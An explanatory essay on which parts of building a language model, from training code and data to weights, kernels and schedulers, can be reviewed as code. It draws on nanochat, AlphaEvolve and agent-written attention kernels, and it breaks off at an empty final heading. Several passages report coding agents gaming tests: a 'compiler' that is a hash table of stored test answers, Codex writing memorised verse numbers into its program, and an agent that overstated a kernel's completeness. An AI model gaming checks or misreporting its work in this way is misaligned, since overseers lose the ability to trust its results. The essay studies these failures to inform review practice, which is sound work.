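# Which parts of AI development can be written as reviewable code

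## How a language model is built from code, data and learned numbers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models.

The artifacts of building a language model are everything the work produces and keeps, including programs, datasets, settings files, and very large files of numbers. People write some of these and can explain them line by line. Others are the output of a computation that ran for hours or months, and nobody chose their contents.

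*nanochat* (2025), a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, illustrates the difference. It puts every stage of building a ChatGPT-like system into one short codebase that a single person can read and run. One script runs all the stages in about four hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), for about $100. The resulting model is weak by current standards, and Karpathy compares a conversation with it to talking to a kindergartener. The stages are broadly the ones that large laboratories go through, with a few omissions discussed below.

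### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies them by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule (nanochat's replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest) and passes the result to the next layer. Karpathy wrote this arithmetic in one Python file, which a programmer who knows the field can follow from top to bottom. The same file describes both a network that produces gibberish and one that can hold a conversation, because the two differ only in their weights.

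Training is how the weights get their values. It needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, the loss at each point in the text is

loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that really came next. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one eighth costs 3 bits, and certainty costs nothing. Calculus then gives, for every weight, a gradient: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step pushes each weight the other way:

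new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that an author picks. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the line above is the simplest one. Optimizers in real use also keep running averages of earlier gradients or reshape the step in some other way. nanochat uses AdamW for its lookup tables and Muon for its big grids of weights, and the code for both fits in a single file.

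All that multiplication happens inside kernels, small, heavily tuned programs that each run one numerical operation on a chip. Karpathy used some kernels written by other people. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), a post about a later version of the project, he credits part of the speed to Flash Attention 3, a set of kernels by Tri Dao and collaborators. These kernels compute attention, the operation through which the network draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. Laboratories run many jobs on thousands of shared chips, so they also need a scheduler, a program that decides which machine runs each job and when. nanochat doesn't need one because it fits on one machine.

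### From web text to a chat assistant

The first ingredient is text, which belongs to neither of the two kinds above. People wrote it, mostly for each other and not to train a model. The model's builders write programs that gather this text, remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and split the rest into files. Sometimes the filter is a trained network that scores pages for quality, so even this early step can involve a computed artifact. Karpathy skipped most of this work by downloading FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text that the company Hugging Face had already cleaned.

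He works out how much text to download in the comments of his launch script, a copy of which the cloud company Hyperstack publishes. The model will have about 561 million weights. A rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research is to train on 20 tokens (the pieces into which the program cuts text) per weight, so the model needs 11.2 billion tokens. At roughly 4.8 characters per token, that is about 54 billion characters. The script rounds up a little and downloads about 24 gigabytes of compressed files.

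A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens. An ordinary program, rather than a person, writes the list of possible pieces. It counts which neighbouring pieces occur together most often, joins the most common pair into a new piece, and repeats until the list has 65,536 entries. *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025) reports one user's run of the nanochat script in October 2025. The tokenizer from that run needed 712 tokens for a Korean sample that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts into 364, but it did slightly better than GPT-4's on a news sample. No line of nanochat handicaps Korean, so the text that the program counted presumably contained very little of it.

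Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. The weights start random, and the program adjusts them with gradient steps on the web text. The published run used 21,400 steps of 524,288 tokens each and took about six and a half hours, on older chips than Karpathy had in mind. At the end, the loss on text kept out of training was 0.81 bits per byte, where a byte (about one letter of English) takes 8 bits uncompressed.

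At that point, the model completed "The capital of France is" with Paris, then repeated the sentence over and over. It gave the correct chemical symbol for gold, but it completed "If yesterday was Friday" with the claim that tomorrow would also be Friday. All of these answers came from the weights, and Karpathy wrote none of them into the program.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, since the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Fine-tuning runs further gradient steps on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The published run did this in two rounds. The first took 765 steps and introduced the conversation format, multiple-choice questions and tool use. The second took 651 steps on 20,843 examples. The training loop hardly differs from the earlier one, and the author mostly contributes the choice of examples. Between the first round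 and the second, the share of problems the model solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, rose only from 4.0% to 6.0%.

The last kind of training gives the model no answers to copy. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring ones likelier. Karpathy's script for this stage, *chat_rl.py*, is short enough to follow in full. For each maths problem the model writes 16 answers. A written function compares the final number with the correct one and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The script then subtracts the average score of the 16 from each score. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Over the N tokens that the model wrote, the loss is

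loss = −(1/N) × Σ (score − average score) × log p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote it. A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of everything in the better-than-average answers and lowers it in the others. (If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, which must happen a lot at these success rates.) In the results that Karpathy published with the project, this stage took the share of problems solved from 4.6% to 7.6%. The user behind the October run left it out.

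A reader can check that grader because a maths problem has a correct final number. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as a good summary or a tactful refusal, has no correct answer to check against. To score these, laboratories often train a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predictions replace their judgement during training. Laboratories may instead use another language model as the judge. In both cases the grader is also a file of weights. nanochat has no reward model, so its grading is easier to read than a commercial system's.

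The last step is serving, in which a program loads the finished weights and runs them for users. The program stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. People write all of this program, and nanochat's version includes a simple chat page for the browser. The program doesn't change the weights, but nearly everything a user would notice depends on them.

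### The sizes of code, data and weights in nanochat

nanochat counts its own code at the end of a run, which makes the sizes easy to set side by side. The first column below holds the published October run, whose owner had changed the code slightly. The second holds a larger model that Karpathy trained from the same project for about $800; the code count there is the one he published with nanochat, taken from a small run.

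| | October run | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,718 | 8,304 |
| Characters of code | 357,831 | 333,989 |
| Training tokens | 11,219,763,200 | about 38 billion |
| Weights | 560,988,160 | about 1.9 billion |
| Weights per character of code | about 1,570 | about 5,700 |

On disk, a character of code takes one byte and a weight usually takes two or four, depending on how precisely the program stores it. Karpathy's 2026 version of *nanochat* stores most weights in four bytes and, on recent chips, the lookup tables in two. The weights from the October run therefore take up between 1.1 and 2.2 gigabytes, which is 3,100 to 6,300 times as much as the code, at about 0.36 megabytes. The training text is about 150,000 times the size of the code.

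The ratio of learned numbers to code grows with the model, because the code hardly grows. Karpathy lists three small edits to the launch script for going from 20 layers to 26: fetch more text; change the number of layers and halve the amount of data each chip handles at once; and repeat that halving in the next stage. A reviewer who had read the smaller model's code would have almost nothing new to read for the larger one.

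These counts are rough. The 8,718 lines include the tests of the model's abilities and the chat interface, but leave out the underlying software, above all PyTorch, the library that computes the gradients. The file that lists the exact versions of these outside packages is 2,004 lines long. In his 2026 post, Karpathy estimates that training a model better than GPT-2, OpenAI's largest model of 2019, takes about 1,000 lines of code, and he expects most improvements to change only three files: the training loop, the network and the optimizer. The leading laboratories do not generally publish such counts, so outsiders cannot work out the ratio for their models.

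The weights are hard to review because nobody specified what value each one should have, so a reviewer cannot look at a single weight and tell whether it is right. Length alone would not be a problem, since a telephone book is also long and anyone can look up an entry and check it.

### Why the question arises now

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the code in this chain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that reads, writes and runs code by itself over many steps.

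The figure is Anthropic's own, about its own product, and covers lines merged into production that its tracking can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracking has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. In January 2026 a spokesperson had given Fortune (2026) a range of 70% to 90% for the whole company. None of these numbers measures who decided what the code should do, and Anthropic says engineers still direct and review the work.

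Figures from elsewhere are lower and mostly older. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* whose researchers examined Python functions on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open software, and estimated that AI wrote about 29% of those from the United States. This estimate has the advantage of coming from outsiders, but it covers all kinds of programmers, so we can learn little from it about AI laboratories.

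More code also means more to review. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck, by its account, so Claude now reviews proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Karpathy has met the same problem on a smaller scale in nanochat, where he asks contributors to declare any part that a language model contributed to substantially and that they did not write or do not fully understand.

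Some researchers already let AI agents edit a model's training file on their own. One possible safeguard is to require AI systems doing AI research to hand over only code that people can review. The value of this rule would depend on which parts of the chain, from kernels to weights, people can review as code, and on how much they would know about the resulting model after reviewing all those parts and finding nothing wrong.

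## What makes something reviewable code

Reviewable code is program text whose behaviour a competent reader can check against a stated purpose before anyone uses it. For that to be possible, a text has to meet four conditions:

1. Its language has a fixed meaning.
2. Somebody has stated a purpose to check it against.
3. A small change to it has an effect that the reader can trace.
4. It is the form in which its makers themselves change the thing.

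Reviewable code must have a fixed meaning, or a reviewer might approve one reading of the text while the machine acts on another. The maths grader in nanochat, for example, compares two numbers and returns 1 or 0, and anyone who knows Python can work out its result by hand. Neural networks also meet this condition, because their arithmetic is as definite as that of any other program.

The stated purpose lets a reader find errors. Suppose the grader compared only the last digit of each answer. A reader could describe exactly what the code does, but would need to know that it should compare whole numbers to recognize the error.

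Traceable changes matter because reviewers usually read only the few lines that changed and count on the rest of the program working as before. That is safe only if they can follow the change to everything it affects. If someone doubles the learning rate in plain gradient descent, a reviewer knows that each weight will move twice as far for the same gradient, but not whether the finished model will be better. Training code can still be traceable, because traceability concerns what the program does when it runs and doesn't require predicting the trained model from the code.

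The condition that reviewers read the same form of the code that its makers edit comes from open-source software. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, quotes the rule that source code "must be the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", so a scrambled copy doesn't qualify. Reviewers need the same protection. If they read a text that a machine generated from the one the makers edit, they lose the names and comments that explain what each part is for, and the next version may replace everything they read.

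### What counts as the source of a trained model

People disagree about the preferred form of a trained model, though hardly anyone argues about it for ordinary programs. The Initiative says it wrote a separate definition for AI because nobody had a clear answer when it began.

One side holds that the weights are enough, together with the code for running them and training them further. Its best argument is that companies themselves modify models this way. When a laboratory wants its model to be more polite or better at maths, it usually fine-tunes the weights it already has, as the October nanochat run did twice, instead of starting again from the web text. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same from the same starting point. Retraining costs far more and produces a different model, so it seems odd to call it a modification. On this view the training data are a tool used to make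 the program. If a coding agent writes an app and the app's owner publishes the code, nobody asks for the agent's training data before calling the app open source.

Others hold that the training data are the source, and they also point to what companies do. The opening post of *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, says that builders repeatedly filter, deduplicate and normalise their data while developing a single model and compare the resulting versions, so they evidently like to modify data. Some changes, such as the post's example of shrinking a model's vocabulary, are also impossible without the data. Similarly, fixing nanochat's clumsy handling of Korean would require a new list of tokens, counted from different text, and then a new round of pretraining. A reply in the thread compares releasing only weights with releasing a compiled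 program and inviting users to edit its raw bytes. In a straw poll reported in the thread, 87% chose data over weights, though only 15 people voted.

The two arguments are about changes of different sizes. Makers start from the weights for a small change and from the data for a large one, so a definition that leaves out either will miss some of what makers do.

The Open Source Initiative takes a middle position in its current Open Source AI Definition (version 1.0, October 2024). It requires publishers to release the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Publishers must list the public data and where to find them, but they may withhold data that they cannot lawfully pass on. The Initiative defends this exception in its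 *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) on the grounds that patients may agree to the use of their records in medical AI but not to publication, and that European law may let developers train on copyrighted text without letting them redistribute it.

Published weights alone therefore don't qualify. In the Initiative's trial assessments, the research models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible licences. The Initiative has since begun meetings on the definition's future, announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), but version 1.0 still stands.

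The definition is about the freedom to modify, and review is closer to study. The Initiative conceded a good deal to its critics on study. The forum thread quotes its view that data are "essential for understanding and studying the system". But neither side's answer would make a model reviewable. People who modify a model through its weights write a fine-tuning script and choose examples, and hardly anyone edits the weights by hand. The makers do edit the training data, which are text, but no reader can trace how adding one page to the web text changes the model. On either account, the programs meet the four conditions and the rest of the model's source does not.

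### Five hard cases

Some artifacts look like code without being reviewable, and others look like raw data but pass.

| | Fixed meaning | Stated purpose | Traceable change | Form its makers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File of tuned constants | Yes | For each constant's role, not its exact value | Yes, if there are few | Unless a search program picks the values |
| Large lookup table | Yes | If each entry has a right answer | Yes | Sometimes |
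| English instructions to a model | No | Often | No | Yes |
| Python file listing a network's weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compiled binary | Yes | Usually | With great effort | No |

Code with tuned constants is still reviewable as long as the constants are few and named. The nanochat launch script uses 20 tokens per weight, and a reader can check that the script multiplies this by the right number of weights and downloads enough text. Finding out whether 20 is better than 15 takes experiments. If a program searched for the values, the reviewer also needs that program, which is part of the source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. There is no sharp line between a dozen named constants, which are settings, and a few million unnamed ones, which are a neural network.

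A lookup table counts as reviewable code if each entry has a right answer, as in a table of sines, which a reader can check against the formula. The entries in nanochat's list of tokens have no right answers, but a reviewer can rerun the counting program on the same text and compare the lists. The reviewer then has to review the program and the text instead of the entries.

A table can also be reviewable but bad. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build large programs from a written specification and a set of tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line hash table that stored a ready answer for each test input. A compiler has to translate programs outside the tests too, so a reviewer who opened the file could reject it quickly.

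English instructions to a model are easy to read, and the people who write them edit them directly. But their effect depends on the model's weights. The behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model, even if nobody edits the text, and a reader cannot predict what changing one word will do. Such instructions are more useful in review as a specification against which someone can judge the resulting program.

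A Python file that lists a network's weights runs like any other Python file, so a rule based only on file type would count it as reviewable code. It fails the other three conditions even if the network is small. The numbers are as hard to judge one by one as they were in the weights file, and the makers would change them by retraining the network. A reviewer could get further only by translating the numbers into a program people can follow, which researchers have done for some small networks.

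A compiled binary is a precisely defined list of instructions for a chip, but it isn't reviewable code because its makers don't work on it directly. Reviewers can instead read the source code, compile it again and check that the result matches the binary. The Open Source Initiative gives the Linux kernel as an example of software that people can reliably rebuild in this way, whereas even a model's creators find training hard to replicate.

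### Readable, explained, reviewed and tested code

Far more text is readable than reviewable. A person can read any page of the web text that nanochat trains on, but nobody stated what that page should do to the model, so a reviewer has nothing to check it against. The same is largely true of a short, clear program whose purpose nobody has stated.

Code can be reviewable without an explanation of why it works well. One line of nanochat's code squares the positive numbers in each layer, and a reviewer can confirm in seconds that it does. The reviewer can approve the line without knowing why squaring should give a lower loss than some other rule, which is a research question. Much of any training recipe consists of choices like this, which people keep because they worked in experiments.

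A text can be reviewable whether or not anybody has reviewed it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added over a million lines. Sumner watched the process and read its outputs for problems. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each line, and he used a test suite with a million assertions to judge whether the result worked. The reviewing instances caught errors, including code that compiled and looked plausible but freed the same piece of memory twice. Sumner works for Anthropic and chose the examples, but they do show that the text could be reviewed, whoever did the reading.

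In *Coding Agents*, the company Amplifying looked at smaller changes. Of 230 changes that agents wrote and developers merged into established GitHub projects in May and June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and a developer may read a change without leaving a record on GitHub.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, has argued that code produced this way becomes a black box because people deploy it without looking inside, just as they ignore the individual weights of a network. *Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem*, a note that reports his argument, replies that code stays open to inspection. Anyone can compare two versions line by line, test a single function or undo one change. The reply overstates the contrast a little, since developers can also test a model and restore an earlier copy of its weights, but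 they would learn almost nothing from comparing two sets of weights line by line. The ability to inspect code protects people only if somebody, or some other program, inspects it.

Testing is the usual substitute for reading the code. A test runs a program on chosen inputs, while a reader can reason about inputs that nobody tried. Tests also work on anything that produces outputs, including a trained model, so a good test result can't show that something is reviewable code.

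Zhao and colleagues measured how far test results can mislead. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, the pass rate was at most 21 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Size explained only part of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

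Programs can also pass their tests and still fall short in ways a maintainer would notice. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had already passed the projects' tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments, so the figure is better evidence of what the tests miss than of what agents can do today.

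### Memorised answers inside an ordinary program

Karpathy's autoresearch project gives a coding agent a training script of about 630 lines and lets it change the script, measure the result and keep whatever helps, hundreds of times without supervision. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to part of an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The program receives an often garbled transcript from a speech recogniser. It must return the verses recited and the words that belong to each, or decline if the recording isn't a recitation.

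The researchers had 258 recordings from the app, with correct answers. They scored each program by adding its error rates for finding the verses, splitting the words and declining, so lower was better. A blank program that always declined scored 2.0. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts. Every attempt started from the same blank file and instructions and ended after 30 experiments or one hour, whichever came first.

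Codex appeared to win by a wide margin, with an average score of 0.0071 against Claude Code's 0.0783. All six runs had arrived at the same basic algorithm, and after 13 experiments, about where Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead. Most of its final lead came later, largely from writing answers into the program. Each verse in this data has a six-digit number, so the researchers counted the different six-digit numbers in each finished program. Codex's three programs, of 456, 387 and 486 lines, contained 39, 19 and 41 of them, while Claude Code's three, of 202 to 341 lines, contained none. One Codex program had an entry that recognised a single garbled transcript and returned its verse. The count would also include any legitimate six-digit constants, so some of the numbers may not be memorised answers.

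The set-up encouraged this because the agents were scored on the same recordings they were working on, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake. The instructions, written in English, didn't forbid the trick, and they called for the simpler of two solutions only when both were equally good. Given the same instructions, the two agents wrote quite different kinds of program.

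In a second study, the researchers let the agents work on 151 recordings and held back 107. They also removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out recordings and isolated the runs from one another. None of the finished programs contained a hard-coded verse number. On the held-out recordings, Codex's average error for finding and splitting verses was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code, so Codex had the better underlying algorithm after all. Its full score was worse, 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so a single mistake carried a penalty of 0.5.

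The researchers changed four things at once, so they can't tell which of them stopped the memorising. They also didn't measure how the programs with memorised answers would do on new recordings, because they had used all 258 recordings for scoring. Three runs per agent on one task are weak evidence about the two agents in general, as the researchers acknowledge. But the counts do show that a coding agent can put learned content into an ordinary program without being asked.

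The conditions must therefore apply to the parts of a file as well as to the whole. An entry that turns one transcript into one verse has a fixed meaning and a traceable effect, but it doesn't serve the stated purpose of recognising whatever people recite. A reviewer can see that and delete it. The researchers found the entries with a short counting script, which would have found nothing if the same answers had been spread across a network's weights.

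Overfitting is harder to spot when it isn't hard-coded. In the second study, two of Codex's programs contained no hard-coded verse numbers but still had about ten times as much error on the held-out recordings as on the ones used to develop them. The overfitting was in rules that looked general. Askarbekuly and colleagues consider this overfitting harmless because the programs still did well on new recordings. But a reviewer would have had to judge each rule on its merits, and could have found the gap only by running the program on recordings the agent had never seen.

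## Kernels and schedulers

The rules that Codex wrote for the recitation app were hard to judge because only a set of recordings defined a right answer. Kernels and schedulers have much clearer requirements. A kernel that multiplies two matrices has to return their product, and a scheduler has to put each job on a machine with enough room for it. These requirements don't depend on which model the laboratory is training, so a reviewer can check the programs before training starts, and a correct kernel stays correct when the laboratory trains a different model.

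### Tiling a matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a grid of numbers. For each entry of the product, the chip takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), and the second has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The top-left entry of the product is

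1×1 + 2×0 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 11

and the whole product has the rows (11, 13) and (27, 29).

Tiling splits this into smaller multiplications by cutting the first matrix into left and right halves and the second into top and bottom halves. The left half times the top half gives the rows (1, 2) and (5, 6). The right half times the bottom half gives (10, 11) and (22, 23). Adding the two results entry by entry gives (11, 13) and (27, 29) again. Both methods use the same 16 multiplications and differ only in the order of the work.

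The order matters for speed because chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from main memory. A chip keeps a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units, and a good kernel reuses the numbers there before it fetches more. For example, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. If the fast memory holds 30,000 numbers, a kernel that computes one entry at a time has to fetch every column of the second matrix again for each row of the first, about a billion fetches in all. A kernel that uses 100 by 100 tiles multiplies 1,000 pairs of tiles and fetches 20,000 numbers for each pair, or 20 million in total. Real chips fetch numbers in blocks, so this count is rough, but it shows how a kernel can become many times faster without changing the answer it is supposed to give.

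### Rounding and the tolerance

In school arithmetic the order of additions makes no difference. On a chip it makes a small one, because the chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. In the 64-bit format that Python uses by default,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Neither line is a bug. The chip can't store 0.1 exactly in binary, and the two orders round at different points.

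The order of addition affects a sum more in shorter number formats. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008. If a chip adds 0.003 to 1 and then adds 0.003 again, each sum rounds back down to 1. If it first adds 0.003 to 0.003 and then adds 1, the result is 1.008. The true answer is 1.006. Kernels reduce these rounding errors by keeping running totals in a longer format.

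Tiling can regroup long sums, so two correct kernels may disagree in their last digits. Testers therefore don't usually ask for identical outputs. They run a reference, which is a slower or more trusted program for the same operation, and require for every entry that

|kernel output − reference output| ≤ tolerance

Someone has to choose the tolerance, which depends on the number format. If it is too tight, the test rejects good kernels for harmless rounding, and if it is too loose, a real bug can pass as rounding. The choice also depends a little on the trained model, since it takes experiments to find how much rounding error is acceptable for a model. But once someone has set the tolerance, a reviewer can apply it without knowing anything about the model.

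### AlphaEvolve's edits to kernels and circuits

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better versions of an existing program. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe how a person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change and writes an evaluation function that scores each result. Language models then read earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, then builds on the promising ones in the next round. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks users to start with code that already works correctly, so that the search can focus on improving its performance.

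Google applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. The best tile size depends on the chip's multiplication unit and memory, the operations before and after, and details of the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. Engineers either find a size by trial, which they have to repeat for every new matrix shape, or write a heuristic that picks a size from the shape. AlphaEvolve rewrote the heuristic and timed each version on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Novikov and colleagues gave it half of the shapes that users of the kernel had needed and kept the other half to test whether the new heuristic worked on shapes it had not been developed on.

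The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if this kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. A reviewer would see ordinary code that takes a matrix shape and returns a tile size. Novikov and colleagues describe no separate human check of its correctness. They argue that the kernel stays correct by construction, because AlphaEvolve could change how the work was divided but not the mathematical operation. Apart from the rounding differences above, this is right. A bad tile size would show up as a kernel that was slow or ran out of memory.

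People had more to check in the circuit edit. Engineers design chips in languages such as Verilog, which describe circuits as text. AlphaEvolve found a short Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. If a value can never exceed 15, for example, four binary digits are enough to hold it, and a fifth wire would always carry a zero. TPU designers read the change in the language they normally use and confirmed that the circuit still did the same job. Google also required the proposal to pass its usual verification methods. The design tools that turn Verilog into a physical layout had found the same saving independently, so the edit mainly demonstrated that AlphaEvolve could find it too.

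AlphaEvolve's change to an attention kernel was the hardest to review. The kernel runs on GPUs when a finished model serves users. Google's compiler translates the kernel's source into several intermediate texts, each closer to the chip's own instructions, and AlphaEvolve edited these texts directly. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel became 32% faster, while Google DeepMind's announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the speedup as "up to" 32.5%. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs became 15% faster.

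The compiler's developers meant the intermediate text for debugging, and programmers don't normally edit it. It therefore fails the fourth condition for reviewable code, that reviewers read the same form the makers work in. Review was still possible because the unmodified kernel provided a complete specification. During the search, the system compared every proposed version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, although Novikov and colleagues don't explain how. The experts' check matters because random inputs can easily miss a rare case, such as a text of one particular length. Google DeepMind suggests that experts can carry such improvements over into their own code, which would also put the improvements back into a form that people maintain.

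### Later uses of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the chip. The post doesn't explain how they checked it, but as with the squaring rule in nanochat, a reviewer can confirm what such a circuit does without knowing why it works so well.

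The same post reports new rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, which took two days to develop, while earlier work had taken people months. It also reports a 20% cut in the extra writing that Google's database Spanner does when it reorganises stored data. *Magellan*, a 2026 paper, extends the approach to compiler heuristics.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Beyer (2026), the product manager who announced this, says that customers provide a baseline and their goals and get human-readable code back. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used AlphaEvolve for kernels on its Frontier supercomputer, repeatedly generating, compiling and validating candidates. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a training pipeline after trying about 6,000 candidate programs, and required the results to stay identical to the last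 bit.

Nearly all of these figures come from Google or its customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* notes that the announcement included no independent benchmarks, and warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluation function fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. Codex did much the same when it wrote verse numbers into its programs. A kernel's evaluator is easier to get right than most because the correct output for any input is known, but someone still has to choose which inputs to test.

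### Two attention kernels written entirely by agents

AlphaEvolve starts from code that experts have already tuned. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write two attention kernels almost from scratch, one for each of Nvidia's last two chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell. The researchers were from the data company Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University. The agents started from slow but general kernels and could not use the libraries that experts normally rely on. The final kernels had about 3,600 lines for Hopper and 10,200 for Blackwell. Claude Opus models wrote all of the kernel code, and the researchers did not write or edit any of it.

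The human input was 162 messages over 16 sessions, during which the agents made about 11,500 tool calls, such as running a compiler or a profiler (a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes). Of the messages, 58 were directives, 44 were questions, and the rest were approvals, corrections and goals. In a typical question, the person asked which cases were lowering the average speed, or whether a limit the agent had reported was really a limit of the chip. They used their expertise in computer systems to decide which measurements to request.

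A program checked correctness by comparing each candidate's outputs with those of the established kernel and with a reference in a more precise 32-bit format, using a tolerance for each number format. A candidate that failed in any scenario scored zero, however fast it was. The scenarios covered different text lengths, number formats and ways of storing earlier tokens. The Hopper kernel passed all 182 scenarios. The Blackwell kernel passed the 154 it could run, and the agents had not yet built support for the other 28.

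The tests needed human attention too. The agent considered one kernel finished because it was correct in 40 of 40 scenarios. A person asked whether those scenarios covered everything real software would need from the kernel. The agent then ran the full set of tests for the operation, and the kernel passed only 52 of 58. For two features the outputs were off by 495× and 103×, far beyond any rounding error. After six fixes, the kernel passed all 58. On another occasion, a language model acting as judge accepted the agent's claim to have met its speed goal, and a person had to overrule it. Oliaro and colleagues concluded that a program should decide such questions whenever it can compute the answer.

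Their published speeds are averages of ratios across scenarios:

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in the speed comparison | 182 | 124 |
| Against the established kernel for that chip | 1.16× | 1.46× |
| Against the fastest available kernel in each scenario | 1.10× | 1.07× |
| Scenarios at least as fast as the fastest available | 121 | 63 |

The established kernels are Flash Attention 3, which nanochat also uses, and its successor, Flash Attention 4. The lower two rows are the harder test because they also include Nvidia's closed library. On Blackwell, the agents' kernel was slower than the best alternative in about half the scenarios. Some of the largest gains came from short jobs, where launching the kernel took much of the measured time. One fast route for reading stored text relied on neat memory layouts that the test program happened to create. Without that route, the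 speed in two long-text scenarios fell from 1.01× and 0.90× to 0.77× and 0.78×.

Results from an earlier agent by the same researchers suggest that speed is harder to achieve than correctness. The agent worked without human messages, and 312 of its 313 candidates were correct, but its best kernel reached only about half the speed of Flash Attention 3. Oliaro and colleagues cite studies by other teams in which 30% to 55% of the kernels that language models evolved were wrong. An automatic check could reject these because the correct output was known in advance.

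The evidence for the two finished kernels comes from these tests, and Oliaro and colleagues don't claim that anyone read all 13,800 lines. They have published the kernels with the test program and records of the agents' work, so others can read them. Until someone does, users depend on the choice of test scenarios, which had already proved too narrow once.

### A scheduling rule short enough to read

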